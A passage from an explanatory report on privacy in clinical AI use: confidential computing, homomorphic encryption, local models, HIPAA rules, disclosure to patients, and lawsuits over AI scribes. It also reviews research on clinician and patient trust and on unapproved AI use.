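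The hospital has to know that it is really talking to such a machine. It finds out through *attestation*:

1. When the protected software starts, the processor calculates a fingerprint of it, a short code that changes if anyone alters the software.
2. The processor signs the fingerprint with a key derived from a secret inside the chip.
3. The hospital's software checks the signature against the manufacturer's records and compares the fingerprint with that of the version it expects.
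4. If both match, it opens an encrypted connection that ends inside the protected memory and sends the query.

Attestation proves which software is running, but not that the software is harmless. If the expected version copies every query into a log for the vendor's engineers, attestation will succeed and the engineers can still read the queries. Someone the hospital trusts therefore has to inspect the software first.

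Measurements of how much this slows a model vary widely. Chrapek and Copik (2025), in *Confidential LLM Inference*, found that Nvidia's H100 chips processed 4% to 8% less text. Wang, Waqas and Smith (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX*, tested two models at Mozilla. Users waited 22% longer for an answer to begin with the smaller model and 28% longer with the larger. Total output fell by about 15% and 17%. (The paper gives 17.7% and 21.1% because it divides the difference by the slower speed.)

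Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, report a performance loss of only 1% to 3% on newer chips with careful configuration, and 30% to 40% with standard software settings. They work for Confidential.ai, so their best figure may be hard for others to reach, but the gap suggests that settings matter a great deal. Much of the slowdown comes from moving data into and out of the graphics processor, not from calculating. This fits with *EnclaveX* (2026), which reports the largest slowdown for short inputs processed a few at a time. Clinicians' questions are often short, but a busy service can process many of them together, which may reduce the slowdown.

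The protection also has known weaknesses. *TEE Anchor* (2026) describes two attacks from 2025, TEE.fail and Battering RAM, in which an attacker inserts a small device between a server's memory modules and their slots. Both exploit the way current processors encrypt the same data at the same memory address identically each time, which lets an observer spot repeats. Fixing this requires new hardware. Guarded data centres make the attack much harder for outsiders, but they offer less protection against the cloud company's own staff, whom confidential computing is supposed to exclude.

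Some attacks don't require physical access. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) demonstrates a software-only attack that extracts a root secret from one generation of AMD server processors. The chip's signing key is derived from that secret, so an attacker who has it could make an unsafe machine pass attestation. Confidential computing is still worth having because an administrator who could otherwise read the text routinely would need a difficult attack to do so. But hospitals shouldn't treat it as proof that the host can't read the text.

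### Computing on text that stays encrypted

*Homomorphic encryption* would remove the need to trust the server, because the server calculates on encrypted data without decrypting them. In a simplified example, a hospital wants a server to add two doses, 900 mg and 300 mg, without learning either. The hospital adds a secret 5,000 to the first and a secret 2,000 to the second, then sends 5,900 and 2,300. The server returns their sum, 8,200. The hospital subtracts the 7,000 it added and gets 1,200 mg.

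Real homomorphic encryption schemes use far stronger encryption and allow multiplication as well as addition, which is enough to build almost any calculation. But they hide each value in random noise that grows with every step, and the software has to keep reducing that noise, which is slow. The encrypted values also take up far more space than the originals. A language model with 8 billion parameters does roughly 8 billion multiplications for each word or piece of a word it writes. Homomorphic encryption can suit a small risk score calculated from a dozen test results, but it still takes far too much computing for the large models that clinicians consult at the bedside.

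### Running the model inside the hospital

Hospitals can avoid sending queries to a vendor or cloud host by running an *open-weight* model, one whose parameters anyone can download, on their own machines. But a model small enough to run on those machines may give worse advice.

In *Augmenting Head and Neck Multidisciplinary Tumor Board Recommendations*, Buhr, Müller and colleagues (2026) tried this with the files of 17 real patients at a university hospital in Mainz, Germany. A tumour board is a meeting at which surgeons, oncologists, radiologists and other specialists agree on a cancer patient's treatment. The researchers gave the files to two open-weight models, Google's Gemma 3 with 12 billion parameters and OpenAI's gpt-oss with 20 billion, both running on an ordinary laptop.

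The ethics committee didn't want the models to steer the board. Board members therefore made their decision first, without knowing which cases the models had processed, and then read the models' advice. They could change the decision only if a model raised something they had overlooked or misjudged. They also rated the advice in anonymous questionnaires.

| Result | Gemma 3 | gpt-oss |
|---|---|---|
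| Agreed with the board on whether to aim for a cure | 16 of 17 patients | 10 of 17 |
| Put the same treatment first | 6 of 17 | 7 of 17 |
| Ratings that said the advice could improve the decision | 30% | 23% |
| Ratings that called the advice potentially hazardous | 27% | 17% |

The board changed its recommendation for one of the 17 patients, after Gemma 3 flagged a scan finding that nobody had followed up. With so few patients, the true share of changed recommendations could be anywhere from almost none to 29%.

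The models made serious mistakes. They sometimes mistook a biopsy for surgery to remove the tumour, and overlooked earlier radiotherapy recorded in the file. They also invented words such as "pulmocarcinoma". gpt-oss brought up PET-CT, an expensive whole-body scan, for 13 of the 17 patients, although the board recommended it for only one. For seven patients, gpt-oss recommended more tests and gave no clear treatment advice.

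Privacy does not fully explain these results. The study had no cloud model for comparison, but in the group's earlier work with invented cases, ChatGPT-4o put the board's treatment first in 52% of cases and Llama 3, an open-weight model, in 48%. The Mainz team also chose compressed models small enough for a laptop and kept the software's default settings, which limited the file and the answer together to about 3,000 words and may have cut off some long reports. Larger models on a hospital server would probably do better, though Buhr and colleagues note that smaller centres may struggle to afford the equipment.

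Local hosting also makes the hospital's own security more important, and the health sector's record is poor. Healthcare Law Insights (2025) reports that HHS counted 102% more large breaches in 2023 than in 2018, and that the 2023 breaches affected 167 million people. These figures include insurers and contractors as well as hospitals. The largest known breach, in 2024, hit Change Healthcare, which processes payments for much of American medicine. A vendor that holds millions of clinicians' queries is a more valuable target than one hospital, but it can usually afford better defences.

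A wrong answer could be more dangerous for the firefighter than a leak. He is probably better off if his clinician uses an approved outside tool, and leaves his name, job and town out of the question, when the best model available locally is much weaker. Local models suit tasks that need identifying details and that smaller models do reasonably well. In the Mainz study, the main such task was checking whether a patient's file was complete.

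### What the US Security Rule requires

In the United States, the HIPAA Security Rule sets the legal minimum for hospitals and their business associates. The current text, eCFR's *Technical safeguards*, requires them to give every user a unique identity, verify that people are who they claim to be, record activity in their systems, protect PHI from improper changes and from interception on networks, and have a way to reach PHI in an emergency.

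ASHA's *HIPAA Security Technical Safeguards*, guidance for speech and hearing professionals, explains that "addressable" safeguards such as encryption and automatic logoff are not optional, though many people read the term that way. An organisation must assess whether it needs each safeguard, and if it decides against one, must document why and adopt a reasonable alternative where there is one. A hospital would find it hard to justify sending queries unencrypted, since almost any web service now includes encryption.

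HHS proposed a much stricter version, which it published in January 2025. HHS's *HIPAA Security Rule Notice of Proposed Rulemaking to Strengthen Cybersecurity* lists the main changes:

- encryption of stored and transmitted PHI, and a second proof of identity at login, both with limited exceptions
- a yearly map of how PHI moves through the organisation's systems, which ought to reveal any AI vendor that receives it
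- a scan for weaknesses every six months and a penetration test every year
- yearly written proof from business associates that their technical safeguards are in place

HHS has not adopted any of this, and the 2013 version of the Security Rule remains in force. Higgins and Hafkey (2026), in *Final action on HIPAA Security Rule modifications now projected for July 2027*, report that the government's July 2026 agenda reclassified the proposal as a "long-term action", after the previous agenda had projected a final rule for May 2026. GAO's *Department of Health and Human Services* covers a HIPAA rule dated 3 December 2026, but that rule changes the Privacy Rule, not the Security Rule.

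The proposal would require encryption that meets "prevailing cryptographic standards" without naming any. The EHR Association, which represents makers of electronic records systems, argues in *HIPAA Security NPRM “Authoritative Sources”* (2026) that organisations would have to guess what compliance means. The criticism is fair, because HHS already names specific federal standards in its guidance on breaches.

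### Which safeguard stops whom

In this table, "thief" means an outsider who intercepts or steals a copy, "colleague" means someone with a valid hospital login, and "outside website" means any service the tool contacts while it answers.

| Safeguard | Thief | Vendor's staff | Cloud host | Colleague | Outside website |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encryption in transit | Yes on the network, except for traffic patterns | No | No | No | No |
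| Encryption at rest | Stolen disks, but not stolen passwords | No | Only if it has no access to the key | No | No |
| Logins, roles and audit logs | Partly | Partly | No | Partly, often after the event | No |
| Redaction before sending | Hides most names | Hides most names | Hides most names | No | Hides most names |
| Zero data retention | Leaves little to steal | Mostly | Stored copies only | No | No |
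| Turning off connected features | Closes a way out for hidden instructions | No | No | No | Yes |
| Confidential computing | Partly | Only if the attested software shuts them out | Yes, except for attacks on the hardware | No | No |
| Homomorphic encryption | Yes, outside the hospital | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Running the model locally | Depends on the hospital's security | Yes | Yes | No | Only if the tool makes no outside connections |

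## Telling patients, and how privacy affects trust and use

The contracts, settings and encryption that protect the firefighter's details can all work without his knowing about them. He will probably never find out that his physician asked an AI tool about his lithium unless she tells him. Whether she should tell him depends mostly on what she did with his information. Surveys and experiments have begun to show whether telling patients about AI use makes them trust their physicians less.

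### When to tell the patient

A patient might want to know about an AI tool because information about him left the hospital, or because the tool influenced his treatment. A clinician who looks up "lithium toxicity" sends nothing about him, and using the answer is much like using a textbook. If she enters the details of his case, both reasons apply. If she uses an AI tool to record his visit, a company receives his voice and everything he said.

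| What the clinician does | What leaves the hospital | What US law generally makes her tell him |
|---|---|---|
| Looks up a topic | Nothing about the patient | Nothing |
| Enters his case in an approved tool | A description that may identify him | Nothing in most states, though Texas is an exception |
| Records the visit | His voice and whatever else anyone says | In some states she needs his consent, and in others her own is enough |

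Gerke and Simon (2025), in *How Should We Think About Ambient Listening and Transcription Technologies’ Influences*, explain that the doctrine of informed consent mostly doesn't require physicians to tell patients about AI scribes. The doctrine typically makes a physician disclose the risks that a reasonable patient would consider significant in deciding about a proposed treatment. It covers procedures and treatments, and transcribing a conversation is neither. They add that, with a few exceptions, physicians have no duty under the doctrine to mention AI that helps them form a treatment recommendation. The doctrine applies even less to a scribe, because a scribe plays no part in the decision.

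That last point may not hold for long. In *Clinician and simulated patient perspectives on ambient AI scribes in psychiatric consultations* (Bokhari, Nawaz and colleagues, 2026), eight psychiatrists in Dubai tried a scribe with actors playing patients. Its draft notes flagged that a psychiatrist had not asked about the patient's forensic history, meaning any dealings with the law. When a scribe shows doctors what they left out, it is starting to affect the assessment.

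States have filled some of the gap. California requires providers to tell patients when generative AI writes clinical messages to them, unless a clinician has read and reviewed the message, so the law doesn't cover a physician's own question to an AI tool. According to *Navigating AI in Mental Health Care and Psychotherapy*, a New Mexico rule in force since November 2025 requires counsellors and therapists who use AI to address informed consent and let clients opt out. Texas goes furthest, because its 2025 law that keeps health records in the United States also requires practitioners to tell patients when they use AI for diagnosis or for treatment recommendations based on the patient's medical record. That requirement might well apply to the lithium question if a Texas practitioner asked it.

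HIPAA does little to help patients learn which vendors receive their data. Hospitals must give patients a general notice of their privacy practices, but the notice need not name vendors. Patients can ask for a list of the hospital's disclosures, but that list can leave out disclosures for treatment. The GDPR goes further by requiring hospitals to tell patients who receives their data, or at least what kinds of recipients do, though hospitals can do this in a notice that few patients read.

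The ethical duty to tell patients is broader than the legal one, and it varies with the reason for telling. Temsah, Muaygil and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Refusal of LLM-Assisted Care*, argue that patients have strong claims over the disclosure of their health information and much less clearly established claims over the tools a clinician reasons with. The closest comparison they find is with trainees taking part in an operation, which patients have a recognised interest in knowing about. On that view, the physician need not mention a literature search, but she should tell the firefighter if she sends a description of him to an outside company or if a model largely decides his dose.

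In Britain, telling patients about the AI company is part of what would make their implied consent real. One objection is that nobody tells patients which laboratory tests their blood, and a special warning about AI would make an ordinary contractor sound dangerous. But patients already expect a laboratory to be involved. The explanation also takes only about five seconds: "I'm checking your dose with an AI tool the hospital has approved, and I haven't given it your name."

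### When the patient says no

Gerke and Simon describe a fictional patient, XY, who plans to ask a new physician, Dr M, whether cannabis and psychedelic mushrooms are causing some new symptoms. XY doesn't want that conversation recorded and declines the hospital's scribe. According to the consent form, refusing will not affect the visit. At the visit, a medical assistant remarks that "most patients consent", and Dr M says, "I rely on this technology to do my documentation and dictation now", then asks whether XY has a specific concern. XY gives in, and when Dr M later asks if there are any other questions, says no.

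The hospital got XY's consent but not the medical information the visit was for. Neither clinician threatened XY, but both presented consent as normal and left XY to justify refusing. Patients who have few other doctors to choose from, or who were brought up to defer to authority, will find it even harder to refuse. Gerke and Simon recommend a short video on the tool's benefits and privacy risks, staff who can answer questions about it, and a workable way to run the visit without it.

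Temsah and colleagues consider a patient who says, "Do not use an LLM [large language model] in my management." They separate a request that clinicians stop doing something, such as sending the patient's data to a vendor, from a request that the hospital provide something, such as a parallel service without AI. They think the request to stop may carry substantial ethical weight, especially where privacy is at stake, while the request for a parallel service has to compete with other patients' needs.

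Suppose the firefighter had said this. His physician could look up lithium without describing him, or phone a toxicologist. She couldn't switch off the drug-interaction alerts in the electronic record, but these don't send his details to anyone. Temsah and colleagues recommend first asking the patient what he is worried about, and here that would probably settle the matter. She should then explain what the tool does and whether information leaves the hospital, work out which uses she can avoid, describe the alternatives, and respect his preference where feasible.

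The distinction works less well for XY. Asking a doctor not to record is plainly a request to stop, but Dr M no longer has another way of writing notes, so agreeing takes extra time. A hospital could weaken every refusal by letting its staff forget how to work without the tool. It seems fair to make the hospital provide the extra time, since it chose to depend on the tool.

Temsah and colleagues also advise clinicians to document the patient's stated reasons for refusing. XY's reason was drug use, so documenting it would put in the chart what XY wanted to keep off the recording. It is enough to write "Patient declined recording."

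A junior doctor interviewed for *Exploring the Potential of Ambient AI for Inpatient Documentation* pointed out that some patients on a ward lack the capacity to consent to being recorded, and the study mentions dementia and delirium. Bokhari and colleagues add that capacity can change during a single consultation, so a patient with mania may agree to a recording and later be unable to reconsider. In emergencies, hospitals treat unconscious patients without consent because they need the treatment. That reason doesn't apply to recording, so the safer default is to leave the AI scribe off.

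### Saucedo v. Sharp HealthCare

The best-known lawsuit over recorded visits began in San Diego in November 2025. Jose Saucedo had an appointment in July at a clinic run by Sharp HealthCare, which had started using Abridge's AI scribe in April. He says he learned of the recording only when he read his notes, as de Marco reported in *Lawsuit claims Sharp HealthCare secretly recorded exam room conversations without patient consent* (2025). The notes included a statement that patients "were advised" of the recording and had "consented". Saucedo says nobody asked him, and his lawyers claim that Abridge's software inserted the statement automatically.

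According to the complaint, the clinic apologised, confirmed the recording and said the file could stay on the vendor's servers for about a month. Saucedo relies on two California laws, one requiring everyone in a confidential conversation to agree to its recording and the other requiring written authorisation before a provider shares identifiable medical information with outside companies. He wants damages, corrected records and an order stopping Sharp from using the tool without proper consent.

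Sharp has declined to comment, and as of early December 2026 no court appears to have ruled on the claims, so they remain allegations. The claim about the automatic statement is the most serious, because hospitals would normally use the chart to prove consent. If software writes "patient consented" in every note, the sentence is not evidence of consent, even for patients who did agree.

His lawyers estimate that Sharp may have recorded more than 100,000 patients. California's recording law allows damages of $5,000 per violation, so at one violation each the theoretical total is $500 million. Sums like that help explain why similar cases have followed:

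- In April 2026 three patients sued Sutter Health and MemorialCare, two other Californian health systems, over Abridge recordings (*Class Complaint and Demand for Jury Trial* (2026)).
- In November a class action under Pennsylvania's wiretapping law followed, involving Abridge, Allegheny Health Network and the insurer Highmark (O’Brien, *Wiretapping class action targets AI in the doctor’s office*, 2026).
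- Also in November, a parent sued Dayton Children's Hospital in Ohio, claiming that nobody mentioned the scribe and that Abridge used the recordings to improve its products. The hospital strongly disputes this (Van Alstin, *Children’s hospital sued for allegedly sharing patient conversations to train AI model*).

Ohio generally lets one party to a conversation record it, so the Dayton plaintiffs probably have to rely more on what happened to the recordings afterwards. An older case described by Gerke and Simon, *US v. Hollern*, suggests that this can matter a great deal. Patients had signed forms allowing a chiropractor to record them for medical purposes, but he used the recordings to teach other chiropractors how to sell long courses of treatment. The patients' consent did not cover that use, and a court convicted him under the federal wiretapping law.

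The same problem could arise from better motives. *Using ambient AI in clinical consultations* proposes that hospitals use transcripts to audit how well their doctors explain their reasoning to patients. This might well improve care, but a patient who agreed to a recording "to help with your notes" has not agreed to its use in an audit.

Sara Geoghegan, a lawyer at the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a campaign group, argues that hospitals should ask for consent separately from their other paperwork and let patients withdraw it. "Once every 10 years is not enough," she says in *The Mercury News* (2026). Clinicians interviewed for *Clinicians’ rationale for editing ambient AI–drafted clinical notes* wanted their employers to standardise the consent process so that they didn't each have to improvise it at every visit. They seem to need the help. In the Dubai simulation, only two of the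 eight psychiatrists said they had asked permission to record, even though a refusal would have had no consequences for them.

### Trust, trustworthiness, willingness and use

Research on whether privacy affects the acceptance of clinical AI often conflates four things. *Trust* is an attitude, roughly a willingness to rely on something when it could let you down. *Trustworthiness* is whether the tool or company deserves that reliance. *Stated willingness* is what people say they would do, and *use* is what they actually do.

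Trust, trustworthiness and use can easily diverge. A reassuring video could raise patients' trust in a vendor that sells their data, without making the vendor any more trustworthy. A tired clinician may use a tool she doesn't trust because it is fast. *Exploring trust factors in AI-healthcare integration* (Mertz, Toskovich and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 40 studies of trust in medical AI and found that only 15 defined trust, each differently, so the percentages in different surveys are hard to compare.

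### What clinicians say affects their trust

Clinicians seldom mention privacy when researchers ask why they trust or distrust a decision-support system. In *Trust in Artificial Intelligence–Based Clinical Decision Support Systems Among Health Care Workers*, Tun, Abdul Rahman and colleagues (2025) reviewed 27 studies from 2020 to 2024 and sorted their findings into eight themes, which include transparency, training and reliability but not privacy. The first column of figures below is a count from the review's list of trust factors found in each study, and the second gives the totals Mertz and colleagues report.

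| Factor | Tun and colleagues, 27 studies | Mertz and colleagues, 40 studies |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy or reliability | 8 | No separate count |
| Transparency or explainability | 9 | 10 |
| Legal liability | 2 | No separate count |
| Privacy or handling of patient data | 1 | 9 |

The only study in the privacy row is a survey of 249 Egyptian physicians that covered whether AI would handle patient data responsibly. Privacy comes up more often in the review by Mertz and colleagues, partly because it included patients and the public, who are the subject of at least four of its nine privacy studies. Even in that review, more studies (19) linked trust to whether the tool was useful.

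These counts reflect what researchers asked about as much as what clinicians care about. Three of the 27 studies in the review by Tun and colleagues concern the same blood-transfusion calculator, and most of the systems are predictive tools for a single task, such as spotting sepsis or choosing a dose of vancomycin, an antibiotic. Such tools typically use data the hospital already has, so clinicians don't have to decide whether to send patient data elsewhere, as they would before entering a patient's history into a chatbot on their phone.

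The hospital study closest to the emergency physician's situation has the same limitation. For *Clinician Trust and Human Factors in AI-Enabled Clinical Decision Support* (2026), Darla, Miltz and colleagues surveyed 57 intensive-care and emergency clinicians at Emory Healthcare in Atlanta in early 2025 and interviewed 11. Of those surveyed, 75% would trust AI for a stable patient, but 44% for a critically ill one. Among the 22 who had used AI at work, 55% named poor training as a barrier, 55% a lack of trust in its recommendations and 32% workflow disruption.

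Privacy is not among the reported barriers, though some of the 18% who answered "other" may have meant privacy. In the interviews, "data concerns" meant bad data going into the model, such as what one emergency physician called "a lot of garbage when it comes to vital signs". The clinicians were judging mock alerts, and some of the researchers work on the trial those alerts came from, so the results provide little evidence about use in practice.

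In *Is accuracy enough?*, Dunker, Bergsjø and colleagues (2026) surveyed 129 patients and 64 staff at Norwegian laboratories that test nerves and muscles. Data security worried 34% of the patients, while more worried about staff relying too much on AI (65%), not being able to speak to a doctor (65%) and responsibility for errors (54%). The most common concerns among staff were who is responsible when something goes wrong (70%) and becoming dependent on AI (63%). The published results give no separate figure for staff concern about data security.

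That suggests only moderate concern about privacy, but concern appears greater when people are asked who holds their data. Dunker and colleagues asked whom people trusted to store and use their health data securely, lawfully and ethically for training AI.

| Who would hold the data | Staff who trust them | Patients who trust them |
|---|---|---|
| Public health services | 78% | 86% |
| Universities and researchers | 71% | 72% |
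| Private health providers | 31% | 23% |
| Commercial suppliers | 8% | 11% |

Norwegians have unusually high trust in their public institutions, only 11% of the invited patients replied, and the survey asked about using data for training, not for answering a doctor's question. These limitations are unlikely to account for a gap of about 70 points. People who aren't very worried about data security in general can still be unwilling to give their data to a company, and companies run most of the tools that clinicians use.

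In these studies, researchers do not appear to have asked clinicians whether they mind who reads their own queries. "Liability" there refers to blame for following bad advice, and clinicians' fear that a lawyer might one day read the log has not been measured.

### How privacy can affect use through trust

In a study covered by the review by Mertz and colleagues, Kaifeng Liu and Da Tao surveyed the Chinese public about AI-based "smart healthcare services" such as automated advice. Worries about losing privacy lowered people's trust but had no direct effect on whether they intended to use the services.

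The word "direct" has a technical meaning here. In this type of model a concern can affect intention along its own path, or it can change trust, which then changes intention. The total effect is the sum of the two:

total effect = direct effect + (effect on trust × effect of trust on intention)

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a one-point rise in privacy concern lowers trust by 0.3 points, and a one-point rise in trust raises intention to use the service by 0.5 points. If privacy concern has no direct effect on intention, its total effect is −0.3 × 0.5 = −0.15, so it still lowers intention, but only through trust. Liu and Tao found that other influences affected intention through trust, so an indirect effect of privacy concern is likely in their data too.

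The study suggests that people may put up with a privacy worry if something else, such as a doctor's recommendation, keeps their trust high. But it surveyed people at only one point in time, so it can't show which attitude came first. It also measured intention among the public, and a clinician whose hospital has already installed a tool may use it whether or not she intended to.

### What patients think and how disclosure changes it

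American patients are wary of how hospitals will use AI. Paige Nong and Jodyn Platt surveyed 2,039 US adults in 2023. About 66% had low trust in their health system to use AI responsibly, and about 58% had low trust in it to make sure an AI tool didn't harm them. In a Pew Research Center survey of about 11,000 Americans in December 2022, 37% thought AI in medicine would make patients' records less secure, and 22% thought it would make them more secure. Both surveys are old by now, and Pew's took place within weeks of ChatGPT's release.

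Experiments suggest that telling patients about AI lowers their opinion of the doctor, at least slightly. Moritz Reis, Florian Reis and Wilfried Kunde (2025) showed 1,276 US adults advertisements for fictional family doctors. The advertisements were identical except that some mentioned that the doctor used AI for administration, diagnosis or treatment. People rated the doctors who used AI as less competent, trustworthy and empathetic, and were less willing to book an appointment with them, even when the AI was used only for administration. In earlier experiments by the same researchers, people rated identical medical advice as less reliable and less empathetic if they believed AI had helped write it.

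The effect looks smaller when people judge something they can use. Joanna Cavalier and colleagues at Duke University asked patients to rate replies to messages they might send to a doctor. Patients slightly preferred the replies AI had drafted, but were slightly less satisfied when told AI had written them. More than three-quarters were satisfied either way.

Experiments outside medicine suggest that a hospital risks losing more trust by saying nothing about its AI use than by telling patients. Oliver Schilke and Martin Reimann (2025) found that people trusted others less when those others admitted using AI, and less still when someone else exposed it. Saucedo's complaint describes how such exposure can happen in a clinic, where patients can read their own notes.

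All of the vignettes also involve strangers. A patient who has known a doctor for ten years has other evidence of her competence, and in three studies that Mertz and colleagues reviewed, patients were more likely to trust an AI tool if their own clinicians endorsed it. Disclosure therefore probably reduces trust less in a real practice than in an online experiment. Even if the loss were large, the clinician would still have a duty to tell the firefighter, because he has a claim to know where his information went, whether or not he likes the answer.

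The amount of detail patients receive may matter more than whether they are told at all. In *Informed Consent for Ambient Documentation Using Generative AI in Ambulatory Care*, 84 of 103 patients (81.6%) would agree to a scribe after a basic explanation, but 57 (55.3%) would agree once they had heard about its AI features, the storage of their data and the companies involved.

The same article contrasts this with Kaiser Permanente in California, where fewer than 0.5% of patients refused a scribe if the clinic had put up a sign or explained it aloud. Part of the gap must come from comparing a hypothetical question with a real visit, in which a patient wants help and doesn't want to be awkward. Another part is presumably that a sign gives little information and needs no reply. Kaiser's low refusal rate is therefore weak evidence that its patients would agree if they knew everything the 103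 did.

### Whether patients say less when someone records them

If recording makes patients hold back, a scribe could document visits more fully while patients disclose less of their history. XY's silence about drugs is fictional, but the ambient consent study raises the possibility that real patients would withhold sensitive information. The Markup's *Your medical provider might be recording your mental health care visits* (2026) reports similar worries among patients and practitioners as more therapists adopt these tools. The older studies in which mental health patients held back after hearing the limits of confidentiality also support this concern.

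In an older study of filmed consultations, Tim Coleman and Terry Manku-Scott compared British general-practice patients who agreed to video recording with those who declined. Most agreed, but younger patients and those with mental health problems were more likely to refuse. The study doesn't show whether the patients who agreed changed what they said.

Recording consultations with an AI scribe might also lead patients to say more. The actors in the Dubai study noticed more eye contact when the psychiatrist wasn't typing, and one said that ten minutes in, "it was like talking to maybe like a friend". But the actors had scripts and no secrets of their own to protect, and the consultations with the scribe always came second, when everyone had had some practice. An actor playing a woman with depression imagined her character worrying that her in-laws would learn she had seen a psychiatrist.

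Nobody seems to have run a trial in which a clinic switches AI scribes on and off at random, then asks patients in a confidential questionnaire whether they decided not to mention anything. Comparing the notes wouldn't show what patients withheld, because a scribe also changes how much of the conversation is recorded.

### Tools the hospital never approved

*Unapproved use*, often called shadow AI, is clinicians' use of AI tools that their organisation hasn't cleared. Wolters Kluwer's *Shadow AI* reports a December 2025 survey of 518 American health professionals (256 providers and 262 administrators). About 17% said they had used an unapproved tool, and another 40% had come across one at work but not used it.

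Wolters Kluwer sells UpToDate, including an AI version that the report recommends at the end, so it gains if hospitals worry about free competitors. The survey also didn't establish how many of those people entered patient details. But people tend to under-report breaking rules, so 17% could easily be too low.

The reasons people use unapproved tools matter more for policy. Almost half of those who had used them wanted a faster workflow, and about a third (only about 29 people) said that their organisation had no approved tool or that the approved one lacked what they needed. Among the providers, 26% (about a dozen people) were curious or experimenting.

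Use of general chatbots is better documented than breaches of policy. Charlotte Blease and colleagues found in 2024 that 20% of about 1,000 British general practitioners had used generative AI in their clinical work. Wolters Kluwer cites another survey in which 58% of frontline staff had used free, generic AI tools for work in the past month. Neither figure shows whether employers had forbidden these tools, and many employers probably had no policy.

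Strict rules may plausibly push clinicians towards less secure tools if the hospital doesn't provide an approved one. A clinician still needs an answer to her question, and blocking a site on the hospital's network doesn't block it on her phone. The Dutch general practice that reported a breach in 2024 had already forbidden what its employee did, so a ban alone doesn't always work.

However, the evidence for displacement is mostly these stated reasons, and they only partly support it. If a third of unapproved users lacked a suitable approved tool, perhaps two-thirds had other reasons, and buying a tool might not change their behaviour. Some clinicians will also obey a ban, but this wouldn't show up in the survey because it didn't compare hospitals with different rules. A hospital's network records would be misleading too, because visits to chatbots would fall after a block whether staff had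 stopped using them or had switched to their phones.

Hospitals could find out by giving an approved tool to some departments several months before others and running anonymous surveys in both groups. Until one does, the reason to provide a tool along with the rule is that it costs little compared with a breach and is useful anyway. Rules also work better if people know them. In the Wolters Kluwer survey, only 9% of providers had helped write or review AI policy, compared with 30% of administrators, and 21% of providers did not agree that their employer communicated its policies clearly.

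### Which design choices anyone has tested

Guidance on clinical AI includes many features that should make people more comfortable, but experiments have tested very few of them for this effect.

| Design choice | What researchers have measured | What nobody seems to have measured |
|---|---|---|
| Running the model on the hospital's own machines | The quality of its advice, as in the Mainz tumour-board study | Whether clinicians or patients accept it more readily |
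| Letting patients opt out of recording | How few do so at Kaiser Permanente | Whether an easy opt-out raises trust |
| Telling patients how long the vendor keeps recordings | Consent after an explanation that covered storage, AI features and companies together | The effect of a short, stated limit |
| Having a public body hold the data | Norwegians' stated trust | Whether it changes anyone's behaviour |
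| Explaining how the tool reached its answer | Trust, with gains in most studies and none in two of those that Mertz and colleagues reviewed | Whether it affects worries about privacy |

The Emory study also tested an "opt-in" design, which 10 of 11 interviewees preferred, but "opt-in" referred to whether an alert waits for the clinician to act on it, not to patient data. Each pair of mock alerts differed in several ways, so it isn't clear which feature the interviewees liked. Eight of the 11 also preferred an alert that didn't mention AI, partly because they were tired of the word. Clinicians who would rather not see an AI label themselves may underestimate how much patients want one.

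Retention limits would be the easiest to test. Hospitals that use scribes already need a consent script, so they could randomly give patients a script saying either "the company keeps the recording" or "the company deletes the recording after 30 days", then count refusals and ask patients what they remember. Before using the second script, the hospital would have to check that the vendor really deletes the recordings.
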